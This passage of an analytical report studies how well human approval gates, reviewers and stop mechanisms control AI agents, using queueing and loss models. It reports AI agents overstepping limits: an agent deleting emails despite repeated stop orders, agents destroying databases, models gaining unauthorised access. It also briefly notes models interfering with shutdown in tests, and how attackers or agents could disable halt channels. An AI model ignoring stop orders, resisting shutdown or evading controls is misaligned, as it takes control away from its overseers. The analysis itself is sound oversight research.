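| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A screening model that escalates few actions lets dangerous ones run without review. Escalating more actions sends the reviewer more harmless requests, which wear down the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. When C is 25 and all 125 actions go to the reviewer, nearly half of the reviews take place at the floor of 0.2.

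Turan stresses that this pattern follows from the fatigue the model assumes and is not a finding about real people. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which Turan admits is optimistic and the tester study contradicts. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, less than the 20 per cent that Turan's exhausted reviewer catches.

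If the testers' catch rate fell steadily from 17 to 5 per cent over 50 prompts, it also fell more slowly than in Turan's model, by about 0.24 percentage points per prompt rather than 2. Each unnecessary request would then do much less damage to later reviews than the simulation implies. Removing those requests could still raise the catch rate from 5 per cent to 17, but reviewers would continue to miss five in six dangerous commands.

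It is also not always clear which requests a reviewer should refuse. Turan labelled the 125 actions alone, then had a language model label them again in the role of three different reviewers. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Real people may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers. But a catch rate always depends on someone's list of harmful actions, and people can agree on that list more easily for planted, obviously dangerous commands than for everyday work.

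### When requests arrive faster than reviews

A reviewer also has limited time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to people who check the output of AI systems. Let ρ (rho) be the share of the reviewer's time that the incoming work would take up. If requests arrive at random and join a single queue, then

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

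Here c² measures how much review times vary, as their variance divided by the square of their average. A few very long reviews therefore lengthen the wait for everyone, even if the average review time stays the same.

Suppose a review takes two minutes on average and c² is 1, so the middle term is 1. One reviewer could then handle at most 30 requests an hour.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time taken up (ρ) | Average wait |
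|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

The wait for approval becomes very long well before the reviewer has no spare time left, and people who must wait an hour for an answer will look for a way around the gate.

The alternative is to review faster. If the reviewer spends one minute on each request instead of two, 30 requests an hour take up only half the time available, and the average wait drops to a minute. The price is a lower catch rate. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review helps less than the one before, and that some errors escape however long the reviewer looks. For a harmful request, this can take the form

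miss rate = m + (1 − m) × e^(−k × minutes of review)

where m is the share of harmful requests that no amount of review would catch and k is the reviewer's skill. With invented values of 0.1 for m and 1 for k, a two-minute review misses 22 per cent of harmful requests and a one-minute review misses 43 per cent. Clearing the queue in this way would nearly double the harm that gets through.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less thoroughly can be the rational choice for a busy reviewer, because time spent on one request delays all the others. In their model, a reviewer under pressure lets more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. An organisation can therefore lower its catch rate by adding agents without adding reviewers, even if the reviewers are neither lazy nor biased.

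With a single coding agent, the queue can't grow in this way, because the agent stops and waits for each answer. The reviewer comes under pressure when supervising several agents. Suppose each agent works for a minute between requests, and each review takes 20 seconds. One person can keep four agents going without a queue. With eight, each agent would spend half its time in the queue, and the person would have to review without a break to keep the wait from getting longer. Someone in that position might well start clicking "approve" without checking the requests.

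Demand for review may also rise when an AI system becomes less reliable. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a system whose reliability changes over time and which passes its riskier cases to a team of human experts. When reliability falls, the safe response is to pass on more cases, but the team can't grow quickly. The best policy in the model passes on fewer cases as the backlog grows and more as the system gets worse, so these aims conflict when both happen at once. Beyond a certain limit, no policy in the model can meet a given safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. This result is purely mathematical, and the paper doesn't estimate the limit for any real team. A company that sizes its review team for an agent's normal behaviour could therefore find the team too small when the agent starts to fail.

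## Stopping: does the intervention work once someone decides to act?

When a person refuses a request or orders an agent to stop, the mechanism that carries out the decision can fail, even if the person is alert and right. Wang and colleagues counted 42 incidents in which a stop or handover failed.

### An agent that kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an agent deleted emails from her inbox while she was telling it to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and receives instructions through messaging apps. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

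*11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) transcribes Yue's screenshot of her conversation with the OpenClaw agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands to delete old emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that it stopped only when she killed all the processes there. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails. The press reports all rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots.

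Yue blamed the loss of her original instruction on compaction, in which an agent replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary to save space. Her real inbox was much larger than the one she had practised on, and the summary left the instruction out. She was not sure this was the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and wondered whether she had missed one.

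Compaction doesn't explain why three new orders failed. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists phrases that abort a run when the user sends them alone. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model at its next step. OpenClaw's code once recognised only six stop words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. A change titled *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added longer phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything".

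If Yue's copy had the short list, the single word "stop" would have matched it, but none of her orders would have. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters pointed this out to her at the time. The short list is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. All three of her orders are on the current list.

In Orseau and Armstrong's model, an interruption replaces the system's own policy. If the model merely reads a message telling it to stop, that policy still determines what it does, so the message is only a request. With a fixed phrase, ordinary program code recognises the words and ends the run, whatever the model would have done next. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a similar design, in which a few exact words starting with an exclamation mark trigger fixed actions such as restarting a stuck session. However,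 a user in a panic has to remember the right words.

### From the order to its effect

A stop order can fail at any of five links between the person and the effect.

The person must have a working channel to the system. A login may have expired, or the control page may run on the same overloaded machine as the agent. Yue's channel worked, but she could only send messages through it, and she needed a way to end the processes on her computer.

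The system must then accept the order and act on it promptly. OpenClaw drops commands from senders who are not on its list of approved users, according to the how-to website All Things How, so a colleague who steps in during an emergency may get no response. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that the program also queues incoming messages so that runs don't collide. A stop order that had to wait in such a queue would arrive after the work it was meant to interrupt. *The stop() command*, from the documentation for the motor-control library tl-elliptec, describes the usual remedy of sending the stop as an urgent message that skips the queue. Even then, the motor finishes any move to a set position that it has already begun.

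An intervention fully stops an agent only if every running process and copy ends. An agent may have started background jobs, scheduled tasks or other agents, and many servers automatically restart a program that stops. In OpenClaw, a background process needs its own kill command, and the FAQ tells users to ask the agent to run it, so the stop depends on the model it is meant to stop. All Things How adds that users often confuse the command that ends one session with the command that shuts down the whole service, and that a second copy of the service may still be running after a shutdown.

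A stop must prevent pending actions from running. Someone can cancel actions still in the agent's own queue, but not always those that another company's computer has already received. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, which documents another agent program's emergency stop, lists network requests already sent among the stop's limits. A single request of this kind deleted PocketOS's database.

Finally, someone must withdraw the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to other systems), or a surviving copy can carry on. Withdrawal can make up for failures at earlier steps, since a copy that nobody has found can do little without access. But some tokens stay valid until they expire, so withdrawal may take an hour to take effect. Under Kang and colleagues' definition, a halt must both suspend the agent and cut its authority to a minimum.

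If each of the five links worked 95 per cent of the time and failures were unrelated, the chain would work 77 per cent of the time. An agent might also resist being stopped, and some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in laboratory tests.

### Enforcement and judgement

An approval gate depends on fewer steps than an override, because it only has to hold an action back. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for robots in simulation. The software sits between an AI agent and a robot arm on a moving base. It checks each request against written rules and, where people share the space, requires human approval for medium-risk and high-risk actions. It blocked every such request that lacked approval. When the researchers removed the approval step, all of those requests went ahead.

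This result measures enforcement, which is whether a refusal holds. The simulation drew approvals at random, so the result involves no human judgement. If approval and refusal were equally likely, the gate would have let through about half of the dangerous requests and still scored 100 per cent. Qin and colleagues say that they tested the mechanism, not the quality of the decisions. The score is also almost guaranteed, because a program that runs only approved actions will block the rest unless it has a bug or the agent finds another route.

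The share of harmful requests that a gate stops is roughly the share that people refuse, multiplied by the share of refusals that block the action. Even if every refusal were enforced, the testers in Anthropic's experiment would stop only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Perfect enforcement would therefore do little for a gate whose reviewers approve nearly everything.

In other parts of the robot experiment, the software intervened as its rules required every time the monitor detected that a running action had broken a rule, but the monitor detected only 61 per cent of violations. Reversing an action was harder than stopping one, and rollback succeeded in only 53 per cent of cases. Some actions had no earlier state to return to, and the experiment set rollback to succeed about nine times in ten for the rest.

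### When nobody answers

A gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. It can refuse them, which engineers call failing closed, or let them proceed, which is failing open. Let a be the chance that nobody answers and m the miss rate when somebody does. The share of harmful requests that get through is

- (1 − a) × m if the gate refuses by default
- a + (1 − a) × m if it proceeds by default

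| Reviewer | Refuse by default | Proceed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, always answers | 10% | 10% |
| Catches 90%, absent for 20% of requests | 8% | 28% |
| Catches 90%, absent for 50% of requests | 5% | 55% |
| Catches 13.6%, absent for 20% of requests | 69% | 89% |

If the gate refuses unanswered requests by default, an absent reviewer is safer than a present one, who might approve something by mistake. But harmless requests also fail, and a team whose work stops every night will look for a way to bypass the gate. If the gate approves unanswered requests by default, the residual risk depends mostly on how often the reviewer is away. An agent that works through the night would then run without a gate for much of the time.

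Whether to proceed or refuse by default when a request goes unanswered depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose one unanswered request in 1,000 is dangerous and would take 1,000 hours of work to repair, while refusing a harmless request wastes half an hour. Proceeding then loses an average of one hour per request, and refusing loses about half an hour. Refusing also prevents the 1,000-hour loss, which matters more than the difference in averages to anyone worried about rare, severe losses.

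Refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Qin and colleagues' system halts all actions if its checking software crashes, and they acknowledge that this could cause failures in time-critical work. For example, an agent that asks permission to restart a cooling pump may do more damage by waiting than by acting. Kang and colleagues suggest a compromise for cyber defence agents. If information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date, the agent can no longer contain threats automatically and can only propose actions.

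A system with a human override keeps running unless someone stops it. Train designers reversed this default with the dead man's handle, which stops the train unless the driver keeps holding it. An agent's permissions could similarly expire every hour unless someone renews them, although people might get into the habit of renewing them without checking.

### A stop that nobody has tested

Engineers have long worked with safeguards that sit idle for years, such as the emergency valve in a chemical plant. In functional safety, the field that deals with such equipment, the standard measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safeguard doesn't work when it is needed. For a stop mechanism, the PFD is 1 minus the intervention reliability.

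An idle mechanism can break without anyone noticing. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which it breaks, and T the time between tests, each of which finds and repairs any fault. An emergency comes on average halfway between two tests, so the mechanism has had T/2 in which to break. For short intervals,

PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

Take a stop that breaks once every five years on average, so that λ is 0.2 per year.

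| Testing | Chance that the stop fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Every week | 0.2% |
| Every month | 0.8% |
| Every year | 9% |
| Never, five years after installation | 63% |

The same stop mechanism can therefore work very well or be nearly useless, depending on how often people try it. Regular use tests the mechanism, but people use the stop meant for the worst emergencies least often.

Software stops break for mundane reasons. An update renames the process the stop command looks for, a permission changes, or the company adds a server the command doesn't cover. These faults usually follow system changes rather than the mere passage of time, so it makes sense to test after every major change as well as on a schedule.

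A test also has to resemble a real emergency. Suppose monthly tests use an agent with no background jobs, and so miss a fifth of the ways the stop can break. Those faults build up undetected, and after five years the chance that the stop fails is 19 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent.

Kang and colleagues propose requiring operators to rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule. If a rollback rehearsal failed or recovery took too long, the agent would lose its authority to act automatically until it passed a new test. They have not measured how often real stops fail.

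### Stops that fail together

A second stop helps less if one cause can disable both. Suppose each stop has a 5 per cent chance of being broken when needed. If their faults are unrelated, both are broken 0.25 per cent of the time, or one time in 400. If a tenth of each stop's failures come from a shared cause, that cause alone disables both 0.5 per cent of the time, and the total chance that both fail rises to 0.7 per cent, nearly three times as high.

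Adding a third stop with the same weakness would reduce the chance that all of them fail only to about 0.51 per cent, because the shared cause would remain. Without a shared cause, all three would fail in about one in 8,000 emergencies.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook in software. A phone app and a web page both fail if they use the same login service and it goes down. GoClaw accepts its emergency phrase through a web page, a terminal and two messaging apps. That helps if one app is down, but if all four use the same code to recognise the phrase, a fault in that code disables them all. Yue's three messages went through the same chat to the same agent, so they were also one stop used three times. Killing the processes on the computer worked because it didn't depend on the chat or the agent.

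Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for halting an agent. They also warn that the safeguards themselves are targets for attackers, a cause of failure that ordinary failure statistics leave out. An intruder, or an agent with stolen credentials, could disable several channels at once and would have a reason to do so.

Process engineers are cautious about counting a person as a safeguard. Layer-of-protection analysis, common in the chemical industry, estimates how much each independent safeguard reduces the chance of an accident. By convention, it usually assumes that an operator's response to an alarm will fail at least about one time in ten (a PFD of 0.1), so the response reduces risk at most about tenfold. People under stress misread alarms, choose the wrong action or respond late, and engineers can't test their responses as thoroughly as they can test a valve.

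Even that credit applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure started the trouble, the required action is clear and practised, and the operator has enough time, typically at least ten minutes. A second alarm to the same operator normally adds no further credit. Supervision of a coding agent rarely meets these conditions, so the 90 per cent reliability in the earlier worked examples is generous.

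### When intervening does damage

A stop that works can still make things worse. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. Knight Capital's staff spread a software fault to more servers while trying to repair it. People also intervene in runs that would have gone well.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when intervention does more good than harm. Their symbols clash with ones already in use here, so the formula below has new ones:

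- f is the share of runs that would fail without intervention.
- s is the rescue rate, the share of those failing runs that intervention saves.
- b is the break rate, the share of runs heading for success that intervention ruins.

change in success rate = f × s − (1 − f) × b

Intervention raises the success rate only if f is greater than b / (b + s), where f is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, b is the share of otherwise successful runs that intervention breaks, and s is the share of otherwise failing runs that it rescues. If b and s are equal, intervention helps only when a run is more likely to fail than to succeed.

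No human took part in the experiments. A small language model, the critic, watched an agent work and estimated the chance that it would fail. If the estimate passed 60 per cent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or warned the agent that it might be going wrong. It could intervene up to three times in a run. Given one failing and one successful example, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94 per cent of the time.

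Vasudev and colleagues tried four versions of the intervention with three agents on three sets of tasks. HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA contains research tasks for an assistant with web access, and ALFWorld contains household tasks for a simulated robot. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Agent | No intervention | Best version | Worst version |
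|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

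No version of the intervention did better than leaving the agent alone in HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points in both. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen in ALFWorld, where it failed nearly every task. Vasudev and colleagues treat that gain as a sign of direction, not a precise estimate, because their test could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 4 points.

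Most of the damage on HotPotQA came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. In one case, the agent immediately identified which actor from the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, and the agent began an unnecessary search and ran out of steps before answering. Interventions like this raised the share of questions that MiniMax left unanswered from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent.

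The main problem was how the agents reacted to being interrupted, rather than how well the critic predicted failure. Even a perfect critic, intervening only in HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, would have added just 4 to 8 points.

Before the full ALFWorld test, a pilot of 50 tasks put Qwen's failure rate at 89 per cent, the rescue rate at about 12 per cent and the break rate at about 56 per cent. The failure rate was just above the threshold of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or 82 per cent, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. The break rate was a rough estimate, however, because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without intervention.

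Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before anyone turns on automatic intervention, but it would be of little use for rare disasters. If one run in 1,000 ended badly, 95 per cent of 50-task pilots would contain no bad runs from which to estimate a rescue rate.

The formula also gives every failure the same weight. With the pilot's rescue and break rates and one bad run in 1,000, intervening in every run would be worthwhile only if a failure were about 4,700 times as bad as a ruined good run. Losing a production database may be that bad, but a wrong answer to a quiz question clearly isn't. A supervisor who can tell good runs from bad ones would break fewer good runs than this calculation assumes.

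A less disruptive intervention also lowers the threshold at which intervening helps. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process, from a temporary intervention, after which the process can resume. Its example is a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children passes. If a pause rescued 12 per cent of failing runs and ruined 1 per cent of good ones, it would raise the success rate whenever the chance of failure exceeded about 8 per cent.

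## Why the worst losses shrink less than the number of failures

Without safeguards, a hypothetical agent would cause ten accidents a year, each destroying 1,000 files. An approval gate that prevents nine of them leaves one accident, which still destroys 1,000 files. An override that always stops an accident after a tenth of the damage leaves ten accidents of 100 files each. The yearly total is 1,000 files either way, but the worst single loss is ten times larger with the gate.

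An approval gate blocks some harmful events and leaves the rest at full size. A human override cuts events short, so the harm that remains depends on how long the override takes. Real accidents also vary enormously in size, so a catch rate or an average delay is not enough to determine what happens to the largest ones.

### A gate in front of heavy-tailed losses

A common model for losses that vary this much is the Pareto distribution, in which

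P(loss > x) = (x₀ / x)^α

Here x₀ is the smallest loss and α (alpha), the tail index, sets how quickly larger losses become rare. If x₀ is one hour of repair work and α is 1.5, one loss in 32 exceeds 10 hours and one in 1,000 exceeds 100 hours. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, and so is CVaR, the average loss over a given worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

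Now add a gate with the same catch rate, c, for harmful requests of every severity. The chance that a harmful request causes a loss above x becomes

(1 − c) × (x₀ / x)^α

With a catch rate of 0.9, losses of every size become ten times rarer, and the expected loss falls tenfold. The size of the once-in-1,000 loss falls by less. Setting the formula equal to a chosen rarity p and solving for x gives

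x = x₀ × ((1 − c) / p)^(1/α)

The gate therefore multiplies the loss at any given rarity by (1 − c)^(1/α) and leaves the tail index α unchanged. With a catch rate c of 0.9 and an α of 1.5, the multiplier is 0.215, so the once-in-1,000 loss falls by a factor of about 4.6, from 100 hours to 22. CVaR is α / (α − 1) times this quantile, so it falls by the same factor, from 300 hours to 65.

This result holds only if α is above 1, and p can be at most 10 per cent because the gate lets only 10 per cent of harmful requests cause any loss. Over the worst 20 per cent of cases, CVaR falls 5.8-fold, and the reduction approaches tenfold as the share grows to include all cases.

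| Tail index α | Once-in-1,000 loss, no gate | With a gate catching 90% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.2-fold |
| 1.5 | 100 hours | 22 hours | 4.6-fold |
| 1.1 | 534 hours | 66 hours | 8.1-fold |
| 0.7 | 19,300 hours | 720 hours | 27-fold |

When α is below 1, as in the last row, the once-in-1,000 loss shrinks by more than the number of failures does. But it is still 720 hours, and the average loss is infinite with or without the gate.

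Bank regulation uses the same mathematics. Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Operational VaR*, studied the losses that banks suffer from events such as rogue trading. They add up all the losses in a year and show that a very high quantile of the total is roughly proportional to

(expected number of events / p)^(1/α)

Cutting the number of events tenfold therefore has the effect worked out above, for a whole year as well as for a single request. When losses are heavy-tailed, an extreme annual total usually comes almost entirely from one huge loss. The formula assumes that the sizes of losses are independent of each other and of the number of losses, and it holds only for heavy tails and very rare totals. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) reports that this kind of approximation is very inaccurate for a lighter-tailed example.

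The formula can be applied to the catch rates in Anthropic's tester study, which Willison discusses. If α were 1.5 and the chance of catching a failure did not depend on its severity, the human testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent would reduce the worst losses by only 9 per cent. The classifier's catch rate of 89 per cent would reduce them by a factor of 4.4.

### Misses that depend on severity

The catch rate may well vary with severity. If the miss rate grows in proportion to severity raised to the power γ (gamma), a larger share of large losses gets through, so the losses people suffer have a heavier tail, with an index of α − γ. This holds up to the severity at which the miss rate reaches 100 per cent, above which the gate has no effect.

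The table below compares three gates that each catch 90 per cent of harmful requests overall, again with an α of 1.5. In the fourth column, γ is 0.5, and reviewers miss 7 per cent of one-hour losses, 67 per cent of 100-hour losses and all losses above 224 hours. In the last column, γ is −0.5, so reviewers do better on larger losses, missing 13 per cent of one-hour losses but 1.3 per cent of 100-hour losses.

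| Loss per harmful request, in hours | No gate | Constant miss rate | Misses rise with severity | Misses fall with severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| Once in 100 | 22 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Once in 1,000 | 100 | 22 | 87 | 10 |
| Once in 10,000 | 464 | 100 | 464 | 32 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 300 | 65 | 295 | 20 |

The gate whose miss rate rises with severity prevents nine in ten harmful events but barely changes CVaR. When the miss rate falls with severity, the gate cuts CVaR fifteenfold, which is more than it cuts the number of failures. The worst losses therefore shrink less than the number of failures if the miss rate is constant and α is above 1, and the difference is larger if severe cases are harder to catch. If reviewers are much better at catching severe cases, the worst losses can shrink by as much as the number of failures or more.

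But the last column is hard for a gate to achieve, because the miss rate has to keep falling towards zero as severity rises. It can't reach zero if some requests get through regardless of severity, as in the quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions that start without approval prompts. If severe requests are as common in those sessions as in the others, the miss rate can't drop below 25 per cent. The once-in-10,000 loss would then fall at most 2.5-fold, even if reviewers in all the other sessions refused every severe request.

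### Are severe cases harder to catch?

There are good reasons to think that approval gates and human overrides reduce the worst losses less than they reduce the number of failures. The worst failures may be new, so reviewers and monitors have no known pattern to compare them with. Some happen too fast for anyone to interrupt, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Reviewers may also be unable to see how much harm an action could do when they approve it, as with the hidden links in the Reddit case.

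Harm can also build up over many steps that each look harmless. An agent allowed to read a customer list and to send email could leak the list by doing both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem, in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests through one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed the earlier steps in chronological order and the other linked them to show their combined effect. Comparing those two groups helps distinguish a lack of information from a failure to connect it.

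However, disasters are often conspicuous. Knight Capital's staff noticed the unwanted shares at once, although they couldn't stop the buying. People also tend to take more care when they know the stakes are high, and an organisation can send its most serious requests to its best reviewers. This only helps if someone recognises that a request is serious before approving it.

Direct evidence is scarce. The tester study planted only clearly dangerous commands, so it can't show how catch rates vary with severity. In Yan's experiment, participants refused a permanent deletion only about as often as a $25 purchase, so whether an action could be undone seems to have mattered little. But none of the unwanted actions could have done serious damage, and people may behave differently when an action could destroy a production database.

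Automated gates raise the same question. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests Anthropic's classifier on 128 prompts built for cases where the user's aim is clear but the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk is not. A miss rate measured on everyday traffic is a poor guide to such cases, where it is also easiest to misjudge scale.

### An override and harm that keeps doubling

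Even a perfectly reliable override can leave a heavy tail if the harm grows quickly enough. Suppose harm starts at x₀ and grows exponentially at rate g, so that after time t it is x₀ × e^(g × t). Someone detects the fault at a constant rate ν and stops it at once. Harm exceeds x only if nobody has detected the fault by the time it reaches x, which takes ln(x / x₀) / g. The chance of that is

P(harm > x) = e^(−ν × ln(x / x₀) / g) = (x₀ / x)^(ν/g)

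This is a Pareto distribution with tail index ν/g. The heavy tail comes entirely from combining exponential growth with a random stopping time, not from anything heavy-tailed in the fault itself. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, proposed this mechanism to explain why power laws are so common, including in the sizes of cities and computer files.

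The average harm is finite only if ν is greater than g. This means the mean detection time must be less than 1/g, which is about 1.44 times the harm's doubling time. The next table shows the harm on either side of this threshold, in multiples of its starting size.

| | Mean delay of one doubling time | Mean delay of two doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Median harm | 1.6 | 2.6 |
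| Once-in-100 harm | 24 | 590 |
| Once-in-1,000 harm | 120 | 14,400 |
| Average harm, no upper limit | 3.3 | infinite |
| Average harm, levelling off at 1,000 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Average harm, levelling off at 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 166 |

Taking twice as long to detect faults squares the harm at every level of rarity. The median harm rises by only about 60 per cent, so in a typical incident the slower team would look nearly as good as the faster one, but the once-in-1,000 harm rises from 120 to 14,400.

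Real harm eventually stops growing. For example, a program that copies itself runs out of computers to infect, and a thief runs out of records to steal. The averages in the last two rows account for this limit. It hardly affects the average with the shorter delay, because someone nearly always stops the harm long before it gets that large. With the longer delay, the average depends heavily on the limit, which may not be known in advance.

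The long tail comes from occasional very long delays in detection. If detection always took exactly two doubling times, harm would always be four times its starting size. If someone checked the system every five doubling times and never missed a fault, harm would be capped at 32 times its starting size. A fixed response time after detection doesn't change the tail index, but it multiplies every loss by the same factor. For example, if stopping the system takes one more doubling time, every loss doubles.

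Like the gate, a stop that sometimes fails leaves some events at full size. With the shorter delay and a ceiling of 1,000, the average harm rises from about 3 to about 13 if the stop fails once in 100 times and nobody tries again. Most of that average comes from the 1 per cent of cases in which the stop fails.

The model's detection rate may not be constant, since large faults are usually easier to notice than small ones. Extreme losses would be rarer than the model predicts if detection speeds up as harm grows, and more common if an incident disables its own monitors. The model also assumes exponential growth, but the file deletions in the Reddit case and the losses at Knight Capital continued at a roughly steady pace once they started. With steady growth and a constant detection rate, doubling the delay only doubles the loss at every percentile. Exponential growth fits better where existing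 harm causes more harm, such as when agents pass an error to other agents, which spread it further.

### Prevention and mitigation in nuclear power

The nuclear industry's record shows how decades of extra safeguards affected the number and size of accidents. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), Sornette, Maillart and Kröger analysed 99 incidents that caused a death or more than $50,000 of damage. The rate of incidents fell by roughly 70 per cent after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, but they found no statistically significant change in how losses were distributed by size. They concluded that the industry had become much better at preventing incidents but not at keeping them from getting worse once they had begun.

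The new safeguards behaved like a gate that catches 70 per cent of failures, regardless of severity. To change the tail, a safeguard has to act during the accident. Sornette and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an accident breaks through one barrier after another, and the damage grows each time. If each broken barrier triples the damage and each barrier fails half the time, the tail index is ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63. If each barrier fails only a quarter of the time, the index doubles to 1.26 and the average loss becomes finite. Halving the number of accidents that start would leave the index at 0.63.

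A larger study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), reached a gloomier conclusion. It collected 174 nuclear accidents and compared those before and after 1980, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. Among accidents costing at least $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier, with an index of about 0.55, meaning that extreme losses grew relative to typical ones. Wheatley and colleagues mention that better control of complex systems often suppresses small events but leads to occasional very large ones, though they leave open whether that happened here.

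Neither study is conclusive. The 2015 comparison uses only 44 accidents from before 1980 and 59 from after. Operators may also have started to report more small accidents, which would lower the median loss without any improvement in safety. Nuclear safeguards include valves, containment buildings and training as well as human judgement, so the studies don't measure the effect of approval gates specifically. They do show that the number of failures can fall sharply while the tail of the loss distribution stays as heavy as before.

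### Many attempts

Even a small miss rate adds up. If a gate misses 1 per cent of harmful requests, and an organisation's agents make 500 independent harmful requests, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3 per cent

On average, five harmful requests get through the gate. To keep the chance of any miss below 5 per cent, the gate would have to miss no more than about one harmful request in 9,750. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the chance of missing at least one of two harmful requests is already 98 per cent.

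If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a company with thousands of agents could quickly reach 500 harmful requests, because that would take only 500,000 requests in total.

More attempts also make the worst loss larger, because each one is another draw from the same distribution of losses. For Pareto losses, Böcker and Klüppelberg show that a high quantile of the total loss grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/α. With an α of 1.5, the once-in-1,000 total for five years is about 2.9 times that for one year. Adding agents has the same effect as adding years. If a company installs a gate that catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and then runs ten times as many agents, its worst losses will be as large as they were before the gate.

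The figure of 99.3 per cent assumes that the misses are independent. At the other extreme, all 500 requests could be copies of one mistake, which the reviewer either recognises or doesn't. The chance of any miss would then be only 1 per cent, but if the reviewer missed the mistake, all 500 would get through. The expected number of misses is five in both cases. Dependence makes failures less likely but much larger, so a low chance of any failure can be misleading by itself.

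### How little anyone knows about the tail

All of these calculations need a tail index, and nobody has a reliable one for losses caused by AI agents. Few severe cases have come to light. Anthropic, for example, has described only four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

The public record also rarely says how large the loss was in each case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports of agents mishandling files, which help identify causes but don't show how losses are distributed. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, places three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of a scale for loss of control. Levels help people compare incidents, but nobody can average them or use them to estimate the tail of the loss distribution. They can also hide how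 severe the worst incidents are. The official scale for nuclear accidents stops at 7, and Wheatley and colleagues calculate that the Fukushima disaster would need a score of 10 or 11 to match its cost.

Even with loss figures, a handful of cases would say very little. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses. Four losses that suggested an index of 1.5 would carry a standard error of 0.75, so the true value could easily be below 1 or above 2. In the earlier example, where the smallest loss is one hour and there is no gate, that uncertainty has an enormous effect on CVaR over the worst 0.1 per cent:

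| Assumed tail index | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63 hours |
| 1.5 | 300 hours |
| 1.2 | 1,900 hours |
| 1 or below | infinite |

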